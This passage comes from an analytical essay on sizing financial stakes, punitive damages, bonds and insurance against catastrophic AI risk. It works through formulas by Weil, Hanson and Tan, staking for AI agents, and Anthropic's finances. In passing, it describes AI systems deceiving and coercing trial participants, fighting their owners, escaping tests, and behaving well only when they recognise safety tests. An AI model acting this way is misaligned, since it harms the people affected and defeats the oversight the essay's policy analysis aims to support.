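Weil's proposal for punitive damages (damages beyond what the victim lost) works on the same principle, with a jury in place of a regulator. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury finds that deploying the system carried the same risk as in the running case. Weil would award each victim $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000, so that the punitive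 damages total $2 billion, the expected harm.

The general formula, from *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is

punitive award = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for courts to compensate. CP is the plaintiff's own loss and CT is the total compensable harm, so CP / CT is the plaintiff's share. EP measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the risk of the injury would also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1, and if they would cut the catastrophic risk by only a tenth, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this measure over all compensable harms. In the clinical trial, each victim's share is 1%, and if all the injuries are equally related to the catastrophic risk, EP / EA is 1.

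Whether this corrects for lawsuits that never happen depends on the meaning of CT, which the post defines as the total expected compensable harm but later treats as the harm the system has actually done. Suppose that at deployment there was a 10% chance that the trial would injure anyone, so the expected harm was $1 million. If CT is this expected harm, each victim's share is 10% and the hundred victims together receive $20 billion. A 10% chance of paying that costs the developer $2 billion on average, as it should. If CT is the actual harm of $10 million, the total award is $2 billion and the developer expects to pay only $200 million.

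So the formula makes the correction under the definition but not under the later explanation, which the worked example follows. The definition fits the post's other claims better. According to the post, a developer that makes small accidents rarer without reducing the catastrophic risk should still expect to pay the same punitive damages, which is true only if each award grows as accidents become rarer. But the definition also needs to account for victims who never sue. If half of all victims never sue, CT has to count only the damages that courts are likely to award, or the developer will pay half of what it should. Weil supports this kind of correction and told AXRP that punitive damages could make up for victims who don't know who harmed them or find a lawsuit too expensive.

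The correction is hard to apply when near misses are very unlikely. At a 1% chance, the award would have to be $200 billion, and most developers would go bankrupt before paying it. Weil acknowledges that if developers and their insurers are confident that such cases won't arise, they may take more catastrophic risk than is good for society. In the discussion below *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he adds that a company might eliminate the near misses without doing much about the catastrophe, so he wants the formula to give heavy weight to the link between the two. He doubts that either problem is likely, and he points out that the law needs only a high probability of at least one case before the catastrophe, not thousands. There is little evidence on whether AI systems will cause a near miss before a catastrophe.

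Courts would also have to change their rules. American law generally reserves punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and judges dislike awards that are a large multiple of the victim's loss. In the clinical trial the multiple is 200. A stake might avoid these objections if the developer accepted the near-miss trigger as a condition of its licence.

Hanson proposed a formula for near misses too, and it does not require anyone to estimate p. In Overcoming Bias' *Foom Liability*, he considers "foom", a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very quickly, escapes its owners and kills everyone. He expects many less extreme accidents for each one like this, and suggests that owners should pay more the closer an accident comes to it:

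damages = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm to the victims, and policymakers choose the values of M and F. N is the number of warning signs, from zero to eight, that contributed to the accident. The signs are that the system was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, had negligent monitors, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control, or stole other people's property. Owners would be liable even if they had been careful, and would have to carry insurance.

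Suppose M is $10 million and F is 5. If a jury in the clinical trial case found three signs (agency, a wide range of tasks and deception), the damages would be $20 million × 125, or $2.5 billion. If it also found that the owners had monitored the system negligently, they would be $12.5 billion. Weil objects that many of the signs are matters of degree, and that counting them equally tracks catastrophic risk only loosely. He told AXRP that Hanson wanted a formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but here one borderline finding changes the damages by $10 billion. The formula's advantage is that people who disagree completely about the probability of catastrophe could still agree on M and F in advance.

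### Two players racing to be first

A developer in a race has another reason to break the rules, because the prize may go to whoever finishes first. Tan models two players competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all human cognitive work. The leader, who deploys first, pays an investment cost I and wins a prize V if the system turns out to be safe. With probability p it is unsafe and both players lose an amount K. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

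leader: (1 − p) × V − p × K − I

follower: − p × K

A player tries to be first if it expects to gain more from leading than from following. The expected loss p × K is the same either way, so it cancels, and the player deploys whenever (1 − p) × V is greater than I. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision, because waiting offers no protection from it. Nuclear deterrence is different because a state that holds its fire can expect to avoid the war, and a more destructive war gives it more reason to hold its fire.

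To fit the running case, suppose each player's loss K is $500 billion, for a total harm of $1 trillion, with p at 0.2% and an investment of $1 billion. A player will race for any prize above about $1 billion. After subtracting its own expected loss, though, it gains from deploying only if the prize is above about $2 billion, and for the two players together the threshold is about $3 billion. If the prize is between $1 billion and $2 billion, a player deploys even though it expects to lose money. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it grows with K.

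The race gets worse if each player believes it is more careful than the other. Suppose a player puts the chance of causing a catastrophe at 0.2% for its own system and 0.3% for its rival's. Getting there first then seems to save it 0.1% of $500 billion, or $500 million, and it will race for a prize of only about $500 million. A player that fears a larger catastrophe will deploy sooner. Tan therefore expects a limited disaster to do little to slow the race unless governments respond by changing what the players stand to win or lose.

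Collateral changes the calculation because only the leader can lose it. In Tan's equation, the leader loses the collateral with probability p, so its expected loss is p × (K + S). To raise the threshold for deploying to the level that is best for both players, p × S must equal their combined expected harm, p × 2K, so S = 2K. Tan calls this the double liability rule. Since K is one player's loss, 2K is the whole harm, $1 trillion in the running case, and the rule is therefore the same as a full-loss bond.

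Tan's description of the mechanism does not match this equation. In the text, the leader forfeits the collateral if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a catastrophe follows. Tan explicitly rejects a penalty that depends on extinction itself. If forfeiture is certain, the leader's payoff becomes

(1 − p) × V − p × K − I − S

and it equals the follower's when V is (I + S) / (1 − p). The threshold that is best for both players is (I + 2pK) / (1 − p). They match when

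S = p × 2K

This is the expected harm to both players, or $2 billion in the running case. Tan's model therefore supports an expected-harm stake under the trigger the text describes. The impossible $1 trillion stake belongs to the outcome trigger, which Tan rejects. A detection gap of 45% would raise the $2 billion to $4.4 billion. A public launch without a certificate would be hard to hide, but a company could use an uncertified system internally for months before anyone outside noticed.

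The stake is this small only because p is small. In Tan's model, p starts near 1 and falls steadily as players spend time on safety research. If each year of research halved p, reaching 0.2% would take about nine years, and a player that deployed after one year would have to post $500 billion.

A certificate also has to be good evidence of safety, because a leader that holds one gets its collateral back, and the cancellation effect then returns for any remaining risk. If a certified system still has a 0.1% chance of causing the catastrophe, its developer ignores $1 billion of expected harm when it decides whether to race.

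Tan's benchmark may also overstate the social value of racing. It counts the whole prize as a gain to the two players together, though the text describes the loser giving up its sovereignty to the winner. If part of the prize is only taken from the loser, society gains less from each deployment, and the stake has to be larger than p × 2K.

### Stakes for AI agents

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes an economy on a public blockchain where AI agents with different owners post stakes, take on tasks and lose money for misconduct. An agent's minimum stake must satisfy a deterrence inequality like the stopping condition, adjusted for agents that cheat as a group. For a $100,000 mission with a threefold safety margin, the minimum is about $376,000. The stopping condition gives almost the same figure if an agent could steal the whole $100,000, has an 80% chance of losing its stake when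 it steals and never loses it otherwise, and the regulator triples the result.

High stakes are affordable here because missions last only hours or days. At a yearly cost of 10%, locking up $376,000 for one day costs about $103. Ruan and Zhang note that this is still about a hundred times or more the cost of running the AI model for the task, and they worry that only well-funded operators would take high-risk work. They suggest that small operators could pool their stakes.

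The design also aims for a wide detection gap. The software mathematically verifies tasks with checkable answers, such as sorting a list. For tasks such as classifying text, several services do the same work and the system compares their answers. People judge the rest. The software freezes any agent that departs from its instructions by more than two standard deviations, and a human can later mark the freeze as a false alarm. This review matters because, if departures follow a bell curve, an honest agent will exceed that limit in one direction about 2.3% of the time.

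The stake is based on the mission's value, which limits what an agent can steal from its client but not the harm it can do to others. An agent on a $100,000 mission could take part in a cyberattack that causes billions of dollars in damage, making a $376,000 stake trivial. The stake also belongs to a human owner, so the threat of losing it works only to the extent that the owner can control the agent.

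A larger stake can even weaken the incentive to behave. The carrying cost dropped out of the stopping condition because a developer pays it either way, but this is true only for a single decision. An agent that stays honest keeps paying the carrying cost for as long as it works, which lowers the value of the future business it would lose by cheating. In the market model of *Tempting the Agent* (2026), a higher stake can locally increase the temptation to defect, but it never makes an honest agent dishonest within the range of stakes the model allows. The paper warns that staking could become self-defeating beyond that range, where tying up the money costs more than honest work pays, but it leaves the analysis for future work.

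### Hidden violations and very large prizes

Every stake in this section must grow as detection gets worse, and a violator can deliberately weaken detection. With the $2.2 billion stake in the table, a violator that cuts its chance of forfeiting from 50% to 10% saves $889 million in expected forfeits, so it would pay up to that much to hide the violation. If false forfeits stay at 5%, the regulator then needs a $20 billion stake to price the same risk. With that stake, even a cut from 10% to 7% is worth $600 million to the violator. Because raising the stake also raises the return on concealment, a regulator may do better to spend money on inspectors.

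A capable AI system might hide its behaviour without its developer's knowledge. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested to Weil that the most dangerous systems may either behave well or do serious damage and get away with it, leaving no near miss to punish. Weil replied that some systems would try to take control and fail, while others would pursue a narrow goal and not care about being caught. But he agreed that the concern is real and that systems that leave no near miss would call for other policies.

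In the soil-carbon problem, if drying the ground shifts every sensor's reading by the same amount, a cheating landowner's readings look exactly like those of an honest one with richer soil. Song and colleagues prove that no penalty based on the readings alone can then deter cheating, as long as honest landowners never lose by having more carbon. If some types of sensor react more strongly to drying than others, the differences between their readings reveal the cheating. Similarly, if an AI system recognises safety tests and behaves well during all of them, more tests of the same kind will not widen the detection gap. The regulator would need evidence that the system can't distort in the same way, perhaps from records of what it does in ordinary use.

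Even with perfect detection, a stake sized to expected harm does not deter violations if the prize is large enough. Suppose that skipping certification raises a company's chance of winning a $1 trillion market by ten percentage points. G is then $100 billion, so the stake must be at least $100 billion even if every violator forfeits it. With a detection gap of 45%, it must be at least $222 billion. The expected-harm stake would still be $2 billion. Tan similarly argues that for AGI, forfeiting the collateral may be "a rational price to pay for total strategic dominance".

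Tan proposes making the prize smaller by guaranteeing the runner-up a share. With the numbers used above, a share of one third raises the threshold for deploying from $1 billion to $3 billion without any collateral, and with equal shares neither player has a reason to hurry. But a winner with total dominance could refuse to pay. Any conduct trigger also needs monitoring, which can backfire late in the race. Tan warns that a player who learns that its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first.

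## Checking whether a frontier AI developer can post the stake

The stakes calculated so far range from $2 billion in the running example to $222 billion for a race over a trillion-dollar market. The richest developers could easily post $2 billion but would struggle to post $222 billion. Whether a developer can post its stake depends on the harm the stake has to reflect and on how much uncommitted cash the developer has.

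### Twelve stakes

The table uses the $1 billion threshold from the state laws, the $1 trillion from the running case, and $82 quadrillion for human extinction, which values each of the 8.2 billion people alive at $10 million.

| Probability in a year | Harm of $1 billion | Harm of $1 trillion | Harm of $82 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | $1,000 | $1 million | $82 billion |
| One in 10,000 | $100,000 | $100 million | $8.2 trillion |
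| 0.2% | $2 million | $2 billion | $164 trillion |
| 1% | $10 million | $10 billion | $820 trillion |

Most companies could post the stakes in the first column, and a large technology company could post those in the second. In the last column, only the stake at one in a million is small enough for any company to hope to raise. At 0.2%, the stake is more than the world economy produces in a year.

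These stakes are deposits, so their yearly cost is much smaller than the amount posted. At the 5% carrying cost used earlier, a $10 billion stake costs $500 million a year. An $8.2 trillion stake would cost $410 billion a year, and it is doubtful that anyone could raise the principal.

### What Anthropic has and what it has promised

Anthropic's finances are the best documented because it had to publish its accounts before listing on Nasdaq in November 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes the company's 30 June figures of $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments.

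Under the terms in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the share sale would have raised at most about $72 billion from the public. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had received about $91.6 billion from the public, at $83 a share, and another $26.0 billion from a private sale to Google, Nvidia and other business partners. The extra $19 billion from the public would cover the running case's stake nine times.

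Adding the sale to the June figures gives about $249 billion, before subtracting fees and whatever Anthropic has spent since June. The $2 billion stake is less than 1% of that. It is also close to the $1.5 billion copyright settlement the company has already faced, which its insurance did not fully cover, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

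Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.66 trillion on 4 December, according to *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026), an article on a German investment site. That is more than the whole $1 trillion harm, but Anthropic could turn its market value into cash for a full-loss bond only by finding buyers for new shares. Its stock market debut, the largest on record, raised $93.5 billion, less than a tenth of what the bond would need. In the first seven trading sessions, the share price ranged from $115.10 down to $73.85, according to finanzen.at's *Where Will Anthropic Stock Be in 5 Years?* (2026), a difference of about $550 billion in market value. A bond made up of Anthropic's own shares would be worth least when someone came to collect it, because a catastrophe caused by its models would probably ruin the company.

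Anthropic has also committed about $900.9 billion to suppliers, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and $451.6 billion of that falls due before the end of 2030. More than $70 billion falls due within 12 months, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Sales were running at $81 billion a year at the end of October, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). At that rate, four years of revenue would come to $324 billion, about $128 billion less than the $451.6 billion due. Covering the gap would leave about $121 billion of the $249 billion, before Anthropic paid any staff.

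This is a pessimistic case, because revenue grew 47% in the third quarter alone. Anthropic can also cancel some contracts, including a lease with SpaceX that it can end on 90 days' notice from 2027, according to Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*. But the company made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, and Goldman Sachs does not expect it to have a year of positive free cash flow until 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. So $100 billion is a generous guess at what Anthropic could lock up for years without relying on growth.

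The economists Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy count liquidity among the limits on environmental bonds, and it limits safety bonds too. A company worth far more than the bond may still lack the cash to post it. It could borrow the stake, but Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and thezvi puts the yield on its junior debt at about 8.5%. If the escrow account paid 4%, a borrowed stake would cost a net 4.5% or so a year, close to the 5% assumed for the running case. Borrowing would be hardest after a near miss, when the regulator would raise the stake and lenders and shareholders would be more wary.

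Cash that Anthropic would hold anyway is much cheaper to post. Muppidi and Hirsch report that Anthropic's cash earned more than $1 billion in interest in the first half of 2026. Moving $2 billion from one interest-bearing account to another would cost the company little beyond the expected forfeiture. The stake would therefore be affordable, but under an outcome trigger it would lose most of its deterrent effect.

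The supply contracts also make a violation more tempting, because Anthropic pays on contracts it cannot cancel whether or not it uses the computers. At $70 billion a year, a two-month delay that idled all of them would waste about $12 billion, compared with the $500 million gain assumed earlier for skipping a two-month test. With a detection gap of 45%, the stake needed to stop the violation would rise from $1.1 billion to about $26 billion. Delaying one product would idle only some of the computers, so $26 billion is close to an upper limit.

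### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI is not publicly listed and publishes no accounts. According to the press reports collected in *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch*, its revenue was about $10 billion in the third quarter and had reached an annual rate of about $50 billion by late November, almost 20% below its own target. Carrying a $2 billion stake would cost 0.2% of that annual revenue. A regulator considering a larger stake would first need to see OpenAI's cash and contracts.

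Google is probably the best placed of the three. Among non-bank companies, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway held more cash than Anthropic at the end of June, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that Google had also announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion. According to Mint, Google owns around 13% of Anthropic, a holding worth over $200 billion in early December. A regulator should ignore that holding when assessing what Google can post, because a catastrophe at either company would probably lower both share prices.

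### The break-even probability

Let L be the money a developer can lock up. The highest yearly probability for which it can post an expected-harm stake is then

p = L / D

| Money available | Harm of $1 trillion | Harm of $82 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 0.2% | One in 41 million |
| $10 billion | 1% | One in 8.2 million |
| $100 billion | 10% | One in 820,000 |
| $249 billion (Anthropic's cash, at most) | 25% | One in 330,000 |
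| $1.66 trillion (Anthropic's market value) | Any probability | One in 49,000 |

A developer with $100 billion to lock up could post the stake for a $1 trillion harm even if its risk were 10%, fifty times the 0.2% in the running case.

A frontier AI developer could hardly ever post a stake sized to its risk of causing extinction. Under the earlier assumptions, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers converts to a risk of about one in 10,000 a year for one of five developers. That requires a stake of $8.2 trillion, about five times Anthropic's market value. Even the median superforecaster's figure, about one in 100,000, requires $820 billion, more than three times the cash.

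A developer that offered $100 billion as an expected-harm stake against extinction would implicitly be claiming a yearly risk below one in 820,000. By the 3/n rule, it would need about 2.5 million developer-years without an extinction to support that claim. The developer can afford the stake only if someone accepts an argument that the risk is very small, and the chance that the argument is flawed may well exceed one in 820,000.

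### A new model every month

The break-even figures are for a developer that posts one stake for everything it does in a year. A regulator could instead collect a stake for each release. According to a Common Dreams opinion piece, Anthropic's prospectus describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of product launches as part of staying at the frontier. The company released about one new model a month in early 2026.

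The money tied up at any time is

number of releases a year × years each stake is held × size of one stake

A developer that releases 12 models a year and posts a $2 billion stake on each for one year has $24 billion in escrow, which costs $1.2 billion a year to carry. If the regulator holds each stake for three years, in case someone steals a model and uses it later, the escrow rises to $72 billion and the carrying cost to $3.6 billion a year. With three-year holds, a developer with $100 billion could post the stakes only if each model had at most about a 0.28% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, compared with 10% if it had to post only one stake. For extinction, the limit falls to about one in 30 million per model.

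The probabilities can be added like the stakes, though the total is slightly too high. Twelve independent 0.2% chances of a catastrophe give a 2.4% chance of at least one, and 36 give about 7%.

Allowing for a tenfold error in p raises each stake to $22 billion, so twelve stakes total $264 billion, more than all of Anthropic's cash.

A regulator has grounds for requiring less than the sum of the stakes for all of a developer's models. If the developer replaces an old model and shuts it down, part of that model's risk ends, and the regulator could return part of its stake. Two models with the same weakness may also pose little more danger together than one does alone. But the developer would have to show that the risks overlap. Otherwise it could split one dangerous product into several versions and ask for a discount on each.

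If five developers each had to put $72 billion in escrow, together they would need $360 billion, about three times what Anthropic and its founders raised in the public and private sales combined.

### Pricing Amodei's 25%

Dario Amodei has put the chance that "things go really, really badly" at 25%, according to the Common Dreams piece. The phrase specifies neither a period nor the size of the harm, so a regulator would have to supply both. If he meant the next 20 years and five developers share the risk equally, the chance is about 1.4% a year for the industry and 0.29% for each developer. With a harm of $1 trillion, the stake is $2.9 billion. The range that Friedman attributes to him starts at 10%, which would make the stake $1.1 billion. Both stakes are close to the running case, and Anthropic could post either immediately.

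But "really, really badly" presumably includes outcomes worse than a $1 trillion loss. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic tells investors AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." If only one in a thousand of Amodei's bad outcomes were extinction, each developer's yearly chance of causing it would be about one in 350,000. The stake for extinction alone would be $234 billion, nearly all the money Anthropic could have had after its share sale.

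A developer could therefore accept its own chief executive's estimate and still post the stake if the regulator left extinction out of the damage figure, D. If the regulator included extinction, the developer would have to reject the estimate or stop development.

### McCluskey's $10 billion to $100 billion

A regulator could set the bond at an amount large developers can afford instead of computing p × D. The blogger Peter McCluskey, responding to Hanson's formula for runaway AI, wants the most ambitious AI laboratories worldwide to carry insurance against roughly $10 billion to $100 billion of damages. He gets this range by imagining an AI that makes a serious attempt to conquer the world, gains apparent control of several nuclear arsenals, and is then shut down without clear harm to innocent people. He guesses that the right penalty would be about $10 billion, give or take a factor of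 ten. He thinks a much larger amount would leave the field to the wealthiest organisations.

McCluskey also guesses that liability would provide about a tenth of the ideal incentive. This matches the top of his range, where a developer with $100 billion at risk would bear a tenth of the expected loss from a $1 trillion harm. A developer with $10 billion at risk would bear a hundredth.

He mainly worries about laboratories that are overconfident about safety but respond rationally to penalties for medium-sized accidents. In his hopeful scenario, insurers at first want more than $10 billion for a policy covering the most reputable laboratories, then sell one for $5 billion, and six months later sell several for $3 billion. On $100 billion of cover, a $3 billion premium would imply up to a 3% yearly chance of a full claim, fifteen times the risk in the running case. He gives this scenario a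 10% chance and gives 55% to a leaky ban, in which officials can't define which research needs insurance and clever start-ups get around the definition. He puts the chance of an important safety benefit at 5%, which he considers a good deal given how bad the position is.

Insurers do not currently sell anything close to this amount. According to the National Law Review, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that for a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity or expertise to provide matching cover, and that the company may be unable to insure some AI liabilities on reasonable terms. The head of the AI insurer Testudo told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but that cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth" (republished by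 Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*). The reinsurer Munich Re sells a policy that covers errors by AI models, with a limit of $50 million. A developer would need 40 of these policies to match the $2 billion stake and 200 to reach the bottom of McCluskey's range.

By mid-2026, insurers had also filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in commercial liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

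McCluskey would accept proof that a developer can insure itself instead of a policy. For now that is the only way to meet his requirement, and for Anthropic the top of the range would take about 40% of its $249 billion. But he names self-insurance as one reason the scheme might fail, because developers might continue at full speed regardless of the liability. Self-insurance also removes an outside audit, since insurers often test an AI system in simulations before they cover it. A regulator could therefore learn something about safety from a $50 million policy that it could not learn from $100 billion of the developer's own cash.

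### Small developers and open models

A start-up with $50 million in the bank can't post a $2 billion bond, however good its safety work. Costanza and Cornwell answer that the purpose of a bond is to keep out firms that can't carry the risk. They give the example of construction, where performance bonds stop fly-by-night firms from cutting corners and underbidding responsible ones. The Texas drilling rule had a similar effect on small firms with poor records.

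An expected-harm stake depends on how dangerous the model is, not on the size of the firm, which makes this answer more reasonable than it first appears. A small company whose model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 trillion loss would post $1 million, so the requirement shuts out a small company only if its model is dangerous.

A small developer's difficulty is proving that its model is safe. The procedure suggested earlier sets a minimum stake of $1 billion to allow for flawed assessments, and that minimum would exclude every small developer, however safe its model is. A regulator could apply the minimum only above a computing threshold, such as the 10²⁶ operations in California's law, but small firms could still do dangerous things with less computing. An independent assessment is also a greater financial burden for a start-up than for Google.

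We have no evidence for AI like the Texas evidence that larger firms are safer. The models that broke into Hugging Face during a test belonged to OpenAI, one of the richest developers. McCluskey was tempted to claim that wealthy organisations are more responsible on average, but the example of Elon Musk led him to decide that this was unclear. If they are not, a stake that leaves only three or four companies in the market gives those companies more power without making anyone safer.

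A regulator would have no natural date on which to return an open-weight developer's stake. The developer publishes the weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, so anyone can download, run and modify it, and no one can recall the copies. A $2 billion stake would cost the developer $100 million a year indefinitely, for a product it may give away. Someone who later strips out the safeguards would add to the risk without posting a stake, and might be impossible to find. McCluskey expects that copies of leading models will seldom be smarter than the originals but might be more dangerous, because they attract reckless tinkerers.

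Considering only the harm, it is fair to impose a permanent cost for a permanent risk. But the stake would also prevent the release of some models whose benefits exceed their expected harm, because users capture most of the benefit of a free model and the developer considers only its own share when deciding whether to post the stake. Shavell identified the same loss in minimum asset requirements.

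### Money taken from safety work

A developer can't spend money held in escrow on safety researchers, which matters more if it is short of cash. A company that can borrow freely should fund any safety project that is worth its cost, with or without a stake, because the stake's carrying cost is the same whether or not it funds the project. A start-up with $200 million that has to lock up $100 million will cut spending, and it may cut safety work first because that work brings in no revenue.

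Carrying the running case's stake would cost Anthropic $100 million a year, about 0.14% of what it owes its suppliers over the next 12 months. But the $38.5 billion stake, at which the yearly cost matched the expected harm, would cost $1.9 billion a year, twice the operating profit Anthropic made in its best quarter.

Costanza and Cornwell argue that a bond gives whoever posts it a strong reason to pay for independent research, because they get the money back only as the uncertainty shrinks. An expected-harm stake can create the same incentive if the regulator keeps revising it. In the earlier example, better evidence cut the stake from $22 billion to $3.7 billion. At a 5% carrying cost, that saves the developer about $915 million a year, so it could spend nearly that much on evaluations and still come out ahead.

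## Choosing how the money is held: worst-case bonds, probability cut-offs, pools and catastrophe bonds

A 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion loss has an expected harm of $2 billion, and a deposit of that size is one way to hold money against the risk. Regulators of mines, chemicals and rockets also deal with harms that are unlikely, expensive and hard to estimate, but they rarely require a deposit equal to the expected harm. Some proposals would require the firm to post the whole loss. Other schemes insure losses unless they are rarer than a chosen probability, collect small payments from many firms, or sell the risk to investors. The choice determines who loses money after a disaster and how much is available to victims.

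### Posting the worst case

Under an environmental assurance bond, a firm posts a sum equal to the largest damage it might plausibly do. Costanza and Perrings outlined the idea in 1990 in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*, as an alternative to regulation that they believed produced lawsuits and discouraged long-term innovation.

In the version Costanza and Cornwell describe, the firm also pays directly for the damage it is already doing. It gets the bond back in portions as the evidence improves, and a quasi-judicial body settles disputes over refunds. If damage occurs, the administrator spends part of the bond on repairs and possibly on compensating victims.

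In the running case the bond would be $1 trillion, regardless of the 0.2% probability. Costanza and Cornwell see this as a strength because they distinguish risk, where the probability is known, from true uncertainty, where it isn't.

According to Kysar, critics object to worst-case sizing more than to any other feature of these bonds, but he thinks it is their main virtue. He argues that regulators can't identify the ideal incentive for many new technologies, even in principle, but that a large refundable bond at least gives firms a reason to find out what their products do. Kysar also values the bond because it lets a firm go ahead despite a credible risk, while a strict precautionary rule would forbid it. But no AI developer could post a $1 trillion bond, so requiring one would remove that advantage and work as a ban.

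Worst-case sizing still requires a judgment about probability, because someone has to decide which disasters are plausible enough to count. If the regulator counts human extinction, the bond rises from $1 trillion to $82 quadrillion.

### Known odds and believable disasters

Perrings (1989), in *Environmental Bonds and Environmental Research in Innovative Activities*, offers a way to make that decision. Even a very new activity consists partly of familiar actions, and past experience gives their probabilities. For these parts the regulator uses the expected loss. For the parts without precedent it uses what Perrings calls the focus loss, the worst outcome that people would not find hard to believe:

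S = expected loss of the familiar parts + focus loss of the new parts

The second term comes from the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who thought that people facing the unknown ask how surprised they would be by an outcome, not how probable it is. Perrings illustrates the difference with the 1986 reactor accident at Chernobyl, which made a meltdown at similar plants seem much more believable even though it may not have changed the probability of one. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models could have a similar effect on beliefs about AI systems escaping their tests.

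Suppose a developer's chatbots cause expected losses of $50 million a year from fraud and outages, which insurers can estimate from claims. Its new agent could also attack a power grid and do $1 trillion of damage, and nobody would be astonished if it did. Perrings's formula gives a bond of $1 trillion plus $50 million, because it includes the full damage from a believable disaster as if the disaster were certain.

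Perrings wants the regulator to revise the bond as evidence comes in, and he cares more about the research this prompts than about the money. The regulator would keep the interest and could spend it on public research. A $2 billion bond earning 4% would provide $80 million a year. The firm would fund its own studies until another dollar of research saved only a dollar in the cost of the bond. Perrings expects these private studies to understate the harm, so public studies are needed as a check.

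He compares the firm to a job seeker who turns down offers until the wage is high enough. The firm keeps researching until the bond is small enough for the launch to pay. If a system would earn $500 million a year after other costs, and a bond costs 5% of its size each year, the developer can carry at most $10 billion:

$500 million / 0.05 = $10 billion

A $1 trillion bond delays the launch until the developer convinces the regulator that no disaster above $10 billion is believable, so nobody has to raise $1 trillion. The weakness is that there is no agreed way to measure whether a disaster is believable. Two officials who disagree about whether the grid attack is believable would set bonds of $1 trillion and $50 million, which differ by a factor of 20,000. Under an expected-harm bond, two assessors who put the probability at 0.02% and 2% would differ by a factor of 100.

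### A bond in a simulated firm

There is a little experimental evidence on worst-case bonds. *An experimental analysis of the effectiveness of an environmental assurance bonding system* (Cornwell and Costanza, 1994) describes a computer game in which a player manages a company for 60 simulated years, choosing how much to produce and how much to spend on reducing waste. At first the company pays for environmental damage after it happens, and a random factor reduces the bill to represent the chance of escaping detection or liability. Between years 20 and 40 the game switches to a bond. The company, which started with assets of 5,000, deposits 1,400 and gets a larger yearly refund the less waste it discharges.

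Thirty-six people, including staff of the US Environmental Protection Agency and students and researchers in Maryland and Stockholm, played 101 games. Cornwell and Costanza scored the players by profit per unit of waste and subtracted the simulation's score with nobody playing. On this measure, players produced more than four times as much waste per unit of profit without the bond as with it. The researchers had expected the bond to help most when enforcement was least certain, but the degree of uncertainty made no significant difference in most of their tests. They suggest that players may not have reacted to the uncertainty because nobody told them how great it was.

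The fourfold difference comes partly from the scoring, which measures how far players improved on the unattended firm, and that firm already did about twice as well under the bond. Practice may also have contributed, because the bond phase always came second in a game, after at least 20 simulated years of play, and players' scores rose as they played more games. Cornwell and Costanza call the results preliminary.

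For AI, the bigger limitation is that the firm in the game pollutes and sees its refund shrink every year, so the players could learn from that. A developer that would lose its stake once in 500 years gets no such feedback.

### Insuring down to one in ten million

A company that launches rockets from the United States has to insure against the harm they might do to people on the ground. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the amount of cover by estimating the "maximum probable loss." The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) defines this as the greatest loss that is reasonably expected, which for harm to third parties means a loss with a probability of at least one in ten million. The cut-off for government property and personnel is one in 100,000 in the current Code.

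The FAA put a dollar figure on a crash by estimating the casualties from falling debris, applying a factor of 1.5 to include those from fires and collapsing buildings, and valuing each casualty at $3 million, according to its report to Congress (2021). The $3 million is less than a third of the $10 million used earlier for a death. An advisory committee, SpARC, has recommended keeping that value and moving the third-party cut-off to one in a million. Losses rarer than that would no longer count, so companies would need less insurance.

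The FAA's *Financial Responsibility* page states that maximum probable loss is "NOT the maximum possible loss." The government takes on part of the difference. The Code of Federal Regulations caps the third-party cover the FAA can require at $500 million, or at the most the world market offers at a reasonable cost if that is less. Above the required insurance, the 2003 edition provides for the government to pay successful third-party claims up to another $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or roughly $4 billion today. The government had a particular reason to accept this, since an international convention, as the FAA's report notes, makes a state that launches a rocket absolutely liable for the damage the rocket does on the ground, but no comparable treaty covers AI.

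An expected-harm stake changes smoothly with p, but a stake set by a cut-off can jump from zero to the whole loss when p is revised slightly. In the running case, a $1 trillion loss has a probability of 0.2%, which is 20,000 times the third-party cut-off, so the maximum probable loss is the full $1 trillion. If the regulator chose a much looser cut-off of 0.3%, the same loss would not count and the developer would owe nothing.

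The method also gives large sums when many sizes of loss are possible. The next table uses the power law from the discussion of errors, with a 1% yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion and a ceiling of $82 quadrillion. A smaller α makes very large losses more common.

| α | Expected harm | Cut-off of 1 in 10,000 | Cut-off of 1 in a million | Cut-off of 1 in ten million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
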